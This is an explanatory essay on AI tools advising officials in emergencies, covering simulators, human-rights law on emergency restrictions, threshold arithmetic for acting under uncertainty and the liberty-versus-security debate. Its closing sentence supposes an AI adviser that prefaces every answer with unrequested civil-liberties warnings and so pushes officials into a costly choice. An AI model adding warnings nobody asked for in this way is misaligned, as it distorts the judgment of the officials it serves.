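# AI advice to officials in emergencies: keeping the costs to liberty and the long-run costs in view

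## How AI tools advise officials in an emergency, and which costs drop out of view

In a pandemic, a flood or a security crisis, officials have to decide quickly on measures that may save lives but also take something away from the people they govern. Many now consult AI tools while they decide. An *AI adviser* is any AI tool that gives an official forecasts, summaries, options or recommendations while a person keeps the decision. A valve that shuts off the gas by itself when a sensor detects an earthquake is not an AI adviser, because no official decides anything. Simulations can be AI advisers, though few people would think of them as AI. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by a network of European science academies for the European Commission, counts them as AI along with machine learning and language models, because all three support or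 automate tasks that would normally need human intelligence.

Officials acting in fear and haste tend to overlook the harm that emergency measures do, especially lost civil liberties and damage that appears years later. An AI adviser can point out these harms, or it can make them even easier to miss by confidently presenting a chart of lives saved. But officials who dwell on the harms of acting may act too late, and an AI adviser can obscure the harm from delay as easily as the harm from a lockdown.

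### Four kinds of tool

Forecasting tools predict the hazard itself. Matias and Brandt (2026), who work at Google, describe the company's models in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*. The models predict flash floods in cities up to 24 hours ahead, river floods up to seven days ahead and cyclones up to 15 days ahead. A forecast gives officials more time to act, but they still have to decide what to do. Anyone can check it afterwards against what happened. SAPEA's reviewers point out that weather prediction has this kind of "ground truth", while questions about human behaviour or vulnerability depend heavily on context and are much harder to score.

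Dashboards merge data that different agencies hold separately. Mary Jo Flynn-Nevins, of the US Council of the International Association of Emergency Managers, explained the demand for them to *Newsweek* by describing fragmented information as a longstanding problem among American emergency agencies (Daftari, 2026, *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response*). In Germany, the research organisation Fraunhofer and its partners are developing RegioGuard-PRO for towns and regional authorities. It will combine weather, traffic, population and infrastructure data with building models and asset values, according to *KI-gestützte Plattform soll Bevölkerung besser schützen* (2026), a release from the German science news service idw. In a flood, it is meant to show which buildings are at risk, which neighbourhoods may be cut off and whether fire engines can still leave their stations.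 The developers expect a working demonstrator in two years. Because the platform's data include asset values, it could count damage to a warehouse from the start, but it would count a month of lost schooling only if somebody thought to add it. Narrower tools do a similar job for text. Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) presents a system that filters and sorts disaster reports so that emergency staff find the relevant ones faster.

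Other programs generate options or rank them. Fraunhofer's *AI Models for Crisis Management* (2026) describes the Lokab project, in which researchers use reinforcement learning to work out logistics strategies for disasters that have wrecked roads and other infrastructure. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and gradually favours those that earn a high score. The designers choose the score, and any harm they leave out of it has no influence on the resulting strategy. Ranking has a milder form of the same problem. NC State News' *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas for Post-Hurricane Rescue Efforts* (2026) covers a tool that predicts which neighbourhoods search-and-rescue teams should put first after a hurricane, and any such ranking has to combine different considerations on a single scale.

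General language models, the systems behind chatbots, take questions and give answers in ordinary words. Their most visible emergency use so far is drafting. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, looks at chatbots as a remedy for badly worded public warnings. But an official who has asked a chatbot to write an evacuation alert can easily go on to ask whether to send it, which makes the chatbot an adviser. A careful reader can list a simulator's inputs and outputs, but a language model can discuss almost any cost, including costs to civil liberties, and whether it raises one unprompted depends on its training and on the wording of the question. Its advice therefore reflects an *implicit weighting*, the value judgement an AI adviser applies when nobody has told it how to weigh different harms.

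Real products mix these kinds. Emergency staff will be able to ask RegioGuard-PRO questions aloud through a built-in language model, which Kai Fischer, one of the product's developers, compares to a chatbot. Daftari cites a RAND count of 1,179 potentially relevant AI products, but we can learn little from that number about how many officials use them or how well they work.

### From the data to the official's page

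A measles tool is a useful example of how advice reaches officials, because the steps are on public record. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US government's public health agency, built the *Measles Outbreak Simulator* to support its response to measles in 2025. The tool contains no chatbot. It simulates an outbreak after measles arrives in a community, with and without public health measures, and compares the results.

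The user of the measles simulator enters a place's population and vaccination rate, then adjusts settings for a vaccination campaign, isolation of people with symptoms, and quarantine of people who have no evidence of immunity. University of Minnesota's *Comparative guide to measles analytic tools* (2026) lists the outputs as estimated cases and hospitalizations with and without these measures. The guide describes the simulator as a tool for the early days of an outbreak, at the level of a county or smaller.

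CDC staff then ran the model for an imaginary community of 15,000 people with five initial infections and 85% overall immunity. They put the results on a handout, *Interventions to Control a Measles Outbreak* (2025), for a toolkit that helps communities prepare. In the model, compared with doing nothing, isolation alone reduces cases by 18%, isolation and quarantine by 49%, and isolation, quarantine and vaccination by 98%. The handout states that it assumes the measures start as soon as anyone detects the disease and half of the eligible people follow the guidance.

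Some costs drop out of view because the simulator's model never included them. Quarantine takes freedom, wages and schooling from healthy people, but the simulator estimates cases and hospitalizations, not school days lost, under any setting. The Minnesota guide lists a separate program for costs, the EPICC Measles Cost Calculator, where users enter the size of the outbreak, the costs and their main assumptions. A county official who wants to weigh quarantine's benefits against its costs must run both tools and combine the results by hand. Even then, a cost calculator is better suited to measuring a hospital bill than the burden of three weeks of confinement.

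A cost can also drop out of view when a model's results are written up. The handout's three percentages don't include a figure for isolation plus vaccination without quarantine, and it can't be worked out from them. The simulator treats the three measures separately, so another run could supply it. This is arguably the figure an official most needs before ordering healthy people to stay at home. If vaccination and isolation alone came close to 98%, quarantine would add very little benefit for the liberty it takes away, but if they fell far short, the case for quarantine would be strong.

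The handout also leaves out the effect of delay. Simulators of this type let users vary when the measures begin, but the handout assumes an immediate start, so readers cannot see how much protection would be lost by waiting two weeks.

These omissions don't make the handout a bad one, since it is a short public explainer and was not written to justify a quarantine order. But a short page is what a busy official reads, and people tend to go along with a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. The two kinds of omission also need different repairs. A known result that was left off the page is easy to add, even mid-crisis, with one more run or one more line. Adding a cost that the model lacks means finding data and building something new, and someone has to do that before the emergency starts.

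### Liberty costs and long-run costs

A *liberty cost* is what people lose when a measure restricts movement, assembly, privacy, choice of school, property or due process. A *long-run cost* is harm that a measure causes months or years later, such as lost schooling, untreated illness, debt or powers that stay in force. The two can overlap, as when phone tracking reduces people's privacy as soon as a city turns it on and continues to do so for years.

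During the Covid-19 pandemic, some governments restricted liberty in bad faith. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Global Health & Human Rights*, China's government manipulated its surveillance app to restrict the movement of activists, and Zambia's banned political rallies under the guise of disease control. Honest officials also harm liberty, and that harm is easier to miss because no one intends it or is looking for it.

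Which costs drop out of view depends largely on when they appear. If a hospital ward fills up this week, officials see it on this week's chart. A seven-year-old who misses a term of reading lessons may show the gap in an exam a decade later, after the committee that closed the schools has dissolved. Officials ordinarily take longer over decisions whose effects reach further into the future, but in an emergency they have only days or hours to consider effects that reach just as far.

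These costs are also spread across many people. One pupil's lost month of school is a small loss, and so is a month of one person's location records. The total across a city may be very large, but no one person's share would make the news, whereas an outbreak has identifiable patients with families.

Hospitals report admissions daily, so modellers can fit a curve to them, but no agency keeps a daily record of lost privacy. SAPEA's reviewers draw a similar contrast between weather and human vulnerability. A developer who builds from the available data will therefore produce a tool that favours what is already measured, even without deciding that liberty matters less.

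The people harmed by emergency measures are seldom present when officials decide on them. An emergency committee has health officials, probably police, and perhaps someone from finance. It doesn't include shift workers who can't work from home, patients whose cancer scans have been postponed, or children.

Officials can overlook the harm of acting or the harm of waiting, depending on the stage of an emergency. In the first days of an outbreak, the harm of waiting is easier to overlook because the deaths are still weeks away, nobody knows who will die, and estimates vary widely. Shopkeepers and parents who object to a closure, however, complain the same day. An adviser that always leans towards caution or always towards freedom would therefore mislead officials at some stage of a crisis.

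### The legal test for restricting rights

International law's test for weighing an emergency against people's rights is set out mainly in Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966 and most states have since joined. When an emergency "threatens the life of the nation" and the state has officially proclaimed it, the state may suspend, or "derogate" from, some of its obligations, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The measures may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, and some rights can never be suspended, including the right to life, freedom from torture and freedom of thought.

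Article 4 is brief, and much of the detail on how to apply it comes from a 1984 meeting. AAICJ's *Siracusa Principles* records that 31 experts in international law met in Siracusa, Italy, that spring to settle how states should read the treaty's clauses on limiting and suspending rights. The UN published the result as the *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985). The Principles do not bind states as a treaty does, but the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, refers to them when it interprets Article 4.

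*Necessity* means that a restriction must meet a pressing public need and be no harsher than its purpose requires. The state has to justify the restriction. *Proportionality* is the usual name for the whole test: a restriction must pursue a legitimate aim, be necessary, restrict as little as possible and do enough good to justify the harm it causes. By the same reasoning, the Siracusa Principles allow a suspension of rights to last only as long, and cover only as much territory, as the threat requires. Legislatures should review the suspension periodically, and the state should examine its continuing consequences as soon as possible after it ends, which amounts to a duty to look for long-run costs.

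Most emergencies don't require a state to suspend any rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already allows states to restrict rights such as movement and assembly, within the same limits of necessity and proportionality that apply to suspending them. The UN Human Rights Committee said in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) that these ordinary restrictions are generally enough even in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident. It applied this reasoning to Covid-19 in its *Statement on derogations from the Covenant in connection with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), and added privacy to the list of rights that states can limit without suspending them. The statement's guidance begins with the duty of states to take effective measures to protect life and health, so a state that does nothing must justify that too.

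The older rules are hard to apply to a new disease. Under the Siracusa Principles, a state that suspends rights must be responding to an actual or imminent danger, and may not act "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". Early in an outbreak, officials may have only an apprehension. A Brocher Foundation (2023) workshop paper identified two gaps in the Principles: scientific uncertainty and the long-term use of health surveillance technology. The International Commission of Jurists' *Principles and Guidelines on Human Rights and Public Health Emergencies* (2024) addresses both. When the evidence is inconclusive and the possible harm serious, a state may act as a precaution, provided that it picks the least restrictive measure that gives adequate protection, publishes its reasons and keeps reviewing them. Before surveillance starts, the state should write a *sunset clause* into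 law, which ends the power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The state should collect the minimum of data, anonymize it, and delete it when it no longer serves the purpose. This document is also guidance, but it comes closer than the others to the questions an AI adviser is likely to meet.

### An invented case: closing schools and tracking phones

In a hypothetical city, an unfamiliar respiratory infection has appeared in several neighbourhoods. Doctors do not yet know how easily children pass it on or how many patients will become seriously ill. The mayor, the health director and the city's lawyer have an AI adviser that combines a case forecast with a language model they can question. The health director asks it whether the city should close all its schools for a month and, during that month, use location data from residents' phones to trace the contacts of infected people.

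Suppose the adviser returns one page with a curve of expected cases without any measures, a much lower curve with both school closures and phone tracking, and a recommendation to proceed. The forecast may be excellent and the recommendation may be right, but the city's lawyer cannot do much with the page because it combines two measures that take away different things and need separate justifications. If closing the schools produces nearly all of the drop, the phone tracking fails the necessity test, but the combined curve does not show this. The page also omits less restrictive options, such as closing only the schools that have cases or offering a tracing app that residents choose to install. The forecast never included lost lessons or parents' lost wages, and the page does not specify who ends the tracking on the thirtieth day or what happens to the records.

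Only a state can suspend its obligations under the Covenant, so the city has to work within the ordinary restrictions. Phone tracking falls under the Covenant's protection of privacy, while the right to education belongs mainly to a sister treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. In practice, much the same conditions apply to both measures. There must be a real need and no milder alternative that would work, the harm must be in proportion to the benefit, and the measure must have an end date.

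The health director can fairly reply that the infection spreads while the lawyer asks for more curves, and that the page leaves out that harm too. If the disease turns out to be severe, a week spent refining the options could do more harm than the month of closure would have, but if it turns out to be mild, the city will have closed its schools and tracked its residents' movements for very little benefit. The officials cannot choose sensibly without some idea of how likely a severe outbreak is and how much worse they would consider a missed epidemic than a needless closure, and so far they have no number for either.

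## The arithmetic of acting under uncertainty

The city's officials need four quantities to work out how likely a severe outbreak has to be before closing the schools and tracking phones is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the outbreak is severe, L the loss if it is severe and the city does nothing, e the share of that loss that the measures would prevent, and C the total cost of the measures, which the city bears whether or not the outbreak is severe.

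If the city does nothing, its expected loss is pL. If it acts, it pays C for certain and still suffers whatever part of the loss the measures fail to prevent, so its expected loss is C + p(1 − e)L. Acting is better when this second sum is smaller than pL. Taking p(1 − e)L away from both sides leaves C < peL, and dividing by eL gives

p > C/(eL).

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the probability of the threat above which a measure is worth its costs. A more serious threat lowers it, and a costlier or less effective measure raises it.

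Officials may find it easier to compare two mistakes than to estimate L and C separately. Suppose the measures would prevent the whole loss, so that e = 1. A false alarm wastes C. A missed emergency results in the loss L, but preventing it would have required C, so the mistake itself leaves the city worse off by L − C. The *cost ratio*, r = (L − C)/C, is how many times worse officials judge a missed emergency to be than a false alarm. Since 1 + r = L/C, the threshold C/L equals 1/(1 + r). An official who thinks a missed epidemic is 19 times worse than a needless closure should act when the probability of an epidemic reaches 5%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains a 5% threshold for treating a patient in the same way.

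Doctors and weather forecasters have used this rule for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. It also weights the harm, so a patient who particularly dreads the side effects gets a higher threshold. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) uses the rule to judge an AI weather model. In its example, relief supplies for a heatwave cost a twentieth of the harm they would prevent, so a city should send them out once the chance of the heatwave passes 5%. A language model's advice also implies a cost ratio, and *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) infers it from several models' answers to medical triage cases.

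Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same harm in both the probability and the loss when using the formula. If p is the chance of a *severe* outbreak, L has to be the loss in a severe outbreak, not an average that already allows for mild ones. The forecast also has to be good near the threshold for acting. In *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), AI models struggled to add value for rain and wind when protection cost less than a hundredth of the loss. In those cases, a missed emergency is at least about a hundred times worse than a false alarm, and a 1% chance is reason enough to act.

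### The city's sum, with and without liberty

Suppose a severe outbreak would cost the city 1,000 invented units if officials did nothing, and the measures would prevent all of that loss. The AI adviser counts only the direct cost of the measures, such as staff and enforcement, and estimates it at 20. The action threshold is then 20/1,000, or 2%. The city's lawyer asks about liberty costs and long-run costs, and the officials settle on 60 for the two together. The total cost, C, rises to 80 and the threshold to 8%.

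If the chance of a severe outbreak is 5%, the measures prevent an expected loss of 50, so the city should close if the measures cost 20 but stay open if they cost 80. If the chance is 30%, they prevent an expected loss of 300, and the city should close in either case.

Nobody can show that 60 is the right figure, because people don't buy and sell the freedom to cross town unobserved and they disagree about what it is worth. The figure for L is also uncertain. The Regulatory Review's *COVID-19 and Uncertainties in the Value Per Statistical Life* (2020) explains that some analysts of Covid-19 measures valued each death prevented at around $10 million while others adjusted for life expectancy, and that uncertainty in these values affects how far the measures are worthwhile. Officials can avoid part of the dispute by asking how high the costs would have to be to change the decision. At 5%, closing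 stops being worthwhile once liberty costs and long-run costs together exceed 30. At 30%, they would have to exceed 280. A health director who puts the liberty costs at 40 and a lawyer who puts them at 90 would therefore make the same decision in either case.

The threshold also has to be calculated separately for each measure. Suppose closing the schools accounts for 50 of the 80 units and would prevent 90% of the loss, while phone tracking accounts for the other 30 and would prevent the remaining 10%. The threshold is then 50/900, or about 5.6%, for closing the schools and 30/100, or 30%, for tracking. At a 10% chance of a severe outbreak, the package as a whole passes because its threshold is 8%, but tracking would fail on its own.

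Leaving a cost out of the calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero. With C at zero, the threshold is also zero, so any chance of a threat justifies any measure that helps. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published forecasts for Britain and the United States and recommended suppressing Covid-19 rather than only slowing it. The team stated that it had not considered the ethical or economic implications. The economist Manski (2020) objects in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* that forecasts about the healthcare system alone cannot support a policy conclusion. Suppression may still have been the right choice, just as closing is right for the city at 30%, but readers could not check that from the Imperial report's numbers.

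### What a week's wait costs

Besides acting today or never acting, the city could wait a week and see. If infections double every three days, they will multiply by 2 to the power 7/3, or about five, in that week.

A doubling time of three days is realistic. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimated that confirmed cases in European countries doubled every three days on average before governments intervened, with a range from 2.2 to 4.3 days. Over that range, a week's delay multiplies infections by three to nine. Most early published estimates were five to seven days, so an AI adviser relying on them would have calculated that a week's delay multiplied infections by only two or three.

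In the city's units, suppose that if the outbreak is severe, the people already infected today will cause 50 units of harm that no measure can prevent, on top of the 1,000. After a week of unchecked growth, that 50 becomes about 250. The same measures, started a week late, now prevent only 800 of the 1,000, so e falls to 0.8 and the action threshold rises from 8% to 10%. A second week would multiply the 250 by five again, to more than the total harm of the outbreak, leaving nothing to prevent. Real outbreaks slow down before that, so the second week's figure is not a forecast, but waiting can still weaken the case for acting.

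Delay can also reduce liberty. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, simulated England's first wave with every measure introduced a week earlier. Confirmed cases by 1 June 2020 fell by 74%, and the time needed in full lockdown fell from 69 days to 35. The simulation assumes that people would have complied equally well a week sooner, when fewer of them had seen anyone fall ill. But the reason an earlier lockdown can be shorter doesn't depend much on such details. Cases grew by about 21% a day before any measures and shrank by about 4% a day under lockdown, so each day of unchecked growth took roughly five days of lockdown to undo.

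An adviser that lists the liberty costs of closing should therefore put the price of waiting beside them, in the same units.

### When waiting is still the better choice

Waiting makes sense if the officials will learn something that could change their minds. Suppose the city can spend a week testing, at a loss of 10 units, and find out for certain whether the outbreak is severe. If it is, the city closes then, losing 80 units from the closure and 200 from the extra harm caused by the delay. The expected loss from this plan is 10 + 280p, leaving aside the 50 units that are lost in any case.

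| Expected loss, in invented units | Severe outbreak 5% likely | Severe outbreak 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Close now for a month | 80 | 80 |
| Test for a week, close only if severe | 24 | 94 |
| Never close | 50 | 300 |

Testing first is the best plan when p lies between about 1.4% and 25%. Below that range the threat is too unlikely to justify the tests, and above it the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of knowing more. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a corresponding pair of limits for doctors, who should test only when the probability of disease lies between them and otherwise treat or withhold treatment without testing.

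The upper limit depends heavily on how fast the disease spreads and how quickly tests give results. Pellis and colleagues found that the effect of distancing measures typically stayed invisible for at least nine days, during which cases could grow eightfold. If the city also needs nine days to learn what it is facing, the upper limit drops from 25% to about 16%. *COVID-19 pandemic-related lockdown* estimates that a delay of about seven and a half days doubles total expected deaths. At that slower pace, the upper limit is above 50%, so the city should test first even when a severe outbreak is 30% likely. The doubling time therefore changes the advice at 30%, which adding the liberty costs did not. Real tests would also leave some doubt, which makes waiting less attractive than it looks here.

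For weather, the gain from waiting is measurable. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) scores AI forecasts for electricity companies that must decide when to send out repair crews. A score of 0 means a forecast is no better than knowing how often outages usually happen. The peak score was 0.377 for forecasts one day ahead and 0.302 for those five days ahead. A company that commits its crews four days earlier loses a fifth of the forecast's value, and can weigh that loss against the benefit of the head start.

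Some models of warning assume that a crisis will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never false. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) uses such a model to find the best time to issue an alert. The assumption may suit a standoff between two hostile states. But a city that applied it to an infection that might fade away by itself would count an unnecessary closure as merely early.

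### Measures that are easy to undo

In the table, closing the schools commits the city to the whole month's cost. Suppose the cost builds up evenly, at 20 units a week, and the schools can reopen as soon as tests show that the disease is mild. Closing now and testing during the first week then costs 10 for the tests, 20 for the week, and another 60 only if the outbreak is severe, for an expected total of 30 + 60p. This beats waiting whenever p is above about 9%, compared with 25% when the city could not reopen the schools early.

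Officials should therefore set a lower threshold for measures they can reverse. A closed school can open on Monday, although its pupils have lost a week of lessons. Phone tracking is harder to undo, because other agencies may already have copied the records, and the city may keep a power it has built and staffed after the need for it has passed. A sunset clause and a duty to delete the data, if enforced, make tracking easier to undo and so lower the probability at which the city can justify it.

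Deaths are irreversible too, and *Epidemic Responses Under Uncertainty* (Barnett, Buchak and Yannelis, 2020) includes this in its model of a cautious planner who is unsure of both the epidemiology and the economics. Uncertainty about how dangerous the disease is led to stricter quarantines, while uncertainty about the economic cost led to looser ones. On balance the planner chose stronger measures, because underestimating a pandemic lets it grow out of control and causes deaths that can't be undone. The model weighs illness against economic cost, though, and a planner who also feared permanent losses of liberty might choose differently.

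### When nobody knows the probability

In the first weeks of an outbreak, the data often can't support an exact value for p. Manski and his colleague Francesca Molinari combined the test data from April 2020 with assumptions weak enough for most people to accept, and could conclude only that between 1.7% and 61.8% of New York's population had been infected by 24 April. Manski calls reporting exact predictions in such conditions "incredible certitude".

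Officials can still reach a decision when they have only a range of probabilities. If the city's experts put the chance of a severe outbreak between 10% and 40%, every value is above the 8% threshold, so they don't need to agree on which is right. The Philosophers' Magazine article *managing our uncertainty in a crisis* argues that ranges are useful in practice because they help officials find actions that do acceptably well across all the possibilities.

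The choice is harder when the range straddles the threshold, say from 2% to 20%. One rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that means closing, since a loss of 80 is better than a loss of 1,000, but the same rule would have the city close for any conceivable catastrophe, however unlikely. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, also considers a rule based on *regret*, the gap between an option's result and the best result achievable by someone who knew the truth. This rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the chance is really 20%, staying open has an expected loss of 200 against 80 for closing, so its regret is 120. If the chance is really 2%, closing loses 80 against an expected 20 for staying open, so its regret is 60. Under this rule, the city should close. If the range were 1% to 10%,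 the largest regret would be 20 for staying open and 70 for closing, so the city should stay open.

In a problem this simple, applying the rule means checking whether the midpoint of the range lies above the threshold. The rule is simple to apply, but it is also open to abuse, because an expert can change the advice without any new evidence by raising the top of the range from 10% to 30%. Manski proposes that society decide what counts as a loss and researchers decide which possibilities are credible. An AI adviser that supplies both the range and the weights makes both decisions, so officials need to be able to see and change each one.

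Manski also considers cases where officials can treat groups differently. The rule then assigns each option a share in proportion to the regret it would avoid. With regrets of 120 and 60, the city would close the schools in two thirds of its districts. He proposed something similar for Covid-19, with some places suppressing the disease and others only slowing it, and the shares changing as evidence came in. Using both policies limits the damage from a wrong choice and lets officials learn which works. But the formula assumes that what happens to one person does not affect another, and infections cross district boundaries. Parents would also want to know why their child's school was closed or kept open as part of an experiment.

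### Rights that a sum cannot outbid

Many lawyers and philosophers think it is a mistake to treat liberty as a quantity, as this calculation does. In their view a right limits what the state may do to a person, and does not belong in C with overtime pay. If liberty is given a fixed value of 60, a large enough threat always outweighs it. If L were 100,000 instead of 1,000, the 8% threshold would fall to 0.08%, and the city could justify tracking every phone on a chance of less than one in a thousand. The calculation also adds up losses across people, so it can favour a grave wrong to a few. If somebody proposed to contain the outbreak by confining only the members of one small religious minority, C might be only 5 units because the group is small, and the plan would pass the test at any probability above 0.5%.

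Defenders of the arithmetic reply that officials who refuse to assign liberty a numerical value trade it off anyway. In *COVID-19*, an essay on cost-benefit analysis, Priel argues that governments facing uncertainty about the pandemic fell back on their political commitments and made concern for individual rights part of an impressionistic calculation of costs and benefits. That is a plausible account of how governments behaved, but it doesn't show that every right should be open to trade-offs.

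An AI adviser can respect the objection by ruling out some options before it calculates anything. The city's lawyers would write the conditions in advance, and these would exclude confining people because of their religion and tracking with no end date. The adviser would then drop any remaining option that prevents no more harm than a milder one. If a voluntary tracing app prevents as much harm as compulsory tracking, the adviser would drop compulsory tracking, whatever the value of p. This is the legal test of necessity, and it closely resembles the rule in decision theory against choosing an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse.

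The calculation includes only the options that are not forbidden. Proportionality still requires weighing their benefits against their harms, so C still includes the loss of liberty from closing the schools. Removing forbidden options first is different from giving them a very large C, because a large enough L can outweigh any C but cannot restore an option that has been removed.

People die when a constraint blocks a measure that would have saved them. The list of constraints should therefore be short, and the adviser should name every option it has removed and the condition that removed it, so that the health director can challenge a mistake. It is less clear whether the adviser should also show how many lives a forbidden option would have saved. The figure would tempt frightened officials to reopen the question, but leaving it out hides the harm the rule does. There is a good case for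 omitting the figure from the emergency advice and publishing it afterwards, when the legislature can reconsider the rule without the pressure of an ongoing emergency.

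## The dispute over liberty and security in emergencies

The city's action threshold was 8% because its officials put the liberty and long-run costs at 60 units. If they had been frightened, they might have put those costs at 20, which would have lowered the threshold to 4%. At a 5% chance of a severe outbreak, the city would then have closed its schools and tracked its residents' phones, which it would not have done with a threshold of 8%.

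Legal scholars have argued since the attacks of 11 September 2001 about whether fear pushes officials towards the lower number. Most wrote about terrorism, and some of their arguments apply poorly to a new disease.

### The case for trusting governments

In *Terror in the Balance*, the American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2007) offer the boldest defence of governments. They argue that a government in an emergency should be free to use any legal instrument that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and that judges should not second-guess it on constitutional grounds.

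They argue that a government can sometimes make people safer without reducing liberty, for instance by fitting stronger cockpit doors. Once it has made every such improvement, it reaches what they call the security-liberty frontier, where more security always means less liberty. In the book excerpts in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), a debate on an international law blog, they argue that a rational and well-functioning government is already on this frontier when an emergency strikes, so it gives up liberty as the threat grows and restores it as the threat fades. They add that governments function no worse in emergencies than in normal times, and that courts have too little information and expertise to choose better policies. They conclude that judges should uphold any measure that has a rational basis, which in practice means nearly all measures.

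Posner and Vermeule's argument depends heavily on the phrase "rational and well-functioning". They define such a government as one that makes no systematic cognitive errors, aims at the welfare of the whole population, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as it was to cut it. Each of their main opponents denies one of these conditions, arguing that officials panic, that majorities push the burdens onto minorities, or that lost liberty doesn't come back.

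On panic, they reply that fear can improve decisions by getting people past inertia, and that nobody can shield any group of decision-makers, including judges, from panic without unacceptable drawbacks. They are right about inertia. When infections multiply fivefold in a week, a health director who is frightened enough to call a meeting tonight does more good than a calm one who waits until Monday. But fear helps much less in choosing among measures. In experiments, frightened people tend to accept restrictions on rights more readily, and people often react to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is, which psychologists call probability neglect.

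The claim that governments are already on the frontier is weaker. The frontier's existence is easy to accept, and the blogger who introduced the symposium called it unassailable, but a government may still be far from the frontier. *Foolish Deference*, the Brennan Center's critical review of the book, questions whether a model of rational actors can describe real governments and disputes that the United States has hardly any slack left. A city that makes tracking compulsory when a voluntary app would work as well gives up liberty without any benefit. In the first weeks of an unfamiliar disease, nobody knows where the frontier lies, so officials could be on it only by luck.

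"No worse than in normal times" is also a modest standard. A government that undervalues privacy every day of the year would meet it.

### Protocols and haste

*In Case of Emergency* (Holmes 2009) opens with Holmes's daughter in a coma after a fall. Two nurses rushed in to give her a transfusion. One read the blood type aloud from the bag, and the other read the patient's name and blood type from her chart. Then they swapped bag and chart and read everything out again. They knew that delay could kill her, but they took the time for this short routine because it can catch fatal mistakes that people make when they hurry.

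Holmes, a law professor at New York University, was answering officials and scholars who said that the war on terror was too urgent for inherited legal rules. He argues that in a hospital, urgency is the main reason for having rules. Staff have no time to think, so they follow steps worked out earlier, which they can practise in advance in a way they can't practise improvising. Some rules, such as washing hands before touching the patient, allow no exceptions, because exhausted people will always find an excuse to skip them.

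Holmes cites a case from Michigan, where intensive care units introduced a five-step checklist and their bloodstream infections fell by two thirds within three months. A federal office that protects research subjects then blocked the checklist because patients and staff had not given informed consent. Holmes treats this as a badly conceived rule getting in the way of a good one. But the officials were also putting a right ahead of patients' lives, so his example supports rules that people have tested and doesn't show that a rule is good merely because it restrains somebody.

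The obvious objection is that nurses see the same problem every day and there is one right blood type, whereas an attack with a smuggled nuclear weapon has no precedent. Holmes replies that his opponents confuse novelty with urgency. Nuclear terrorism is a new threat, but it will last for decades, which leaves plenty of time to consult and revise. And in every crisis, however new, people under stress freeze, fixate on one danger and miss another, and are slow to admit mistakes.

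Holmes wants different rules for different emergencies. When staff have only seconds to act, they need commands, such as "always wash your hands". In a longer crisis, officials need rules about how to decide, like the medical rule that a patient should get a second opinion before major surgery. Holmes argues that although nobody can specify in advance exactly when a government may hold a person without charge, a legislature can specify the steps officials must take first.

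A new epidemic fits this scheme poorly because it is both unfamiliar and urgent. The city's officials have no tested procedure to follow, and they can't spend a month on second opinions while cases double every three days. They could use a second opinion that takes ten minutes, and an AI adviser could plausibly provide one. Whether it would do so well is an empirical question that the hospital analogy can't settle. The Michigan result is evidence about checklists and infections, and Holmes has no comparable trial of legal safeguards in counterterrorism.

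Kahn (2015) argues in *Philosophy and the Politics of Unreason* that a state that takes up killing and dying is often acting out a meaning through sacrifice, so urging reasonable reform on it misses the point. If that is right, a checklist would have little effect on leaders who want a crackdown for what it expresses. Kahn's account seems less likely to explain why a health director closes schools.

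Holmes also attacks the trade-off itself. *En cas d'urgence* (Holmes 2009), a lecture given in Paris the same year, proposed replacing the choice between liberty and security with a choice between one kind of security and another. He objects that the usual image of a pair of scales leaves out the possibility that liberty makes people safer. For example, rules that keep police from using illegally obtained evidence discourage raids on innocent households, which helps keep communities willing to share information about real plots.

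The city has the same problem. If residents believe the police will see their location records, some will leave their phones at home or avoid getting tested. The measures then prevent less harm, which raises the action threshold. Even an official who places no value on privacy would have to account for this effect.

### Panics about liberty

In *Libertarian Panics*, published two years before the book, Vermeule (2005) made a different argument against the critics. On the standard account, frightened publics demand repressive measures because people misjudge risks, copy one another and hide their doubts. Vermeule accepts this for the sake of argument, but observes that the same mechanisms can equally well convince a public that a justified security measure is an outrageous attack on its freedom. He calls such episodes *libertarian panics*, says they have occurred regularly in American history,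 and suggests that the country was then in one, reacting irrationally to small legal changes made after September 2001.

History News Network's *Libertarian Panics* (2005), a blog post by a former student of Vermeule's, explains how people can fear a visible danger more than a likelier one. A parent may worry more about a school shooting than about a car hitting their child on the walk to school, although the car accident is more likely. Similarly, one widely shared story about a family the police traced by mistake could lead a city's residents to overestimate the danger of phone tracking.

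Suppose such a story led the officials to put the liberty costs and long-run costs at 300 units instead of 60. The total cost would be 320 and the threshold 32%. If a severe outbreak were 30% likely, the city would keep its schools open, giving up an expected benefit of 300 to avoid costs that the officials would have put at 80 if they were calm. An AI adviser that opened every answer with a warning about civil liberties could help cause this.

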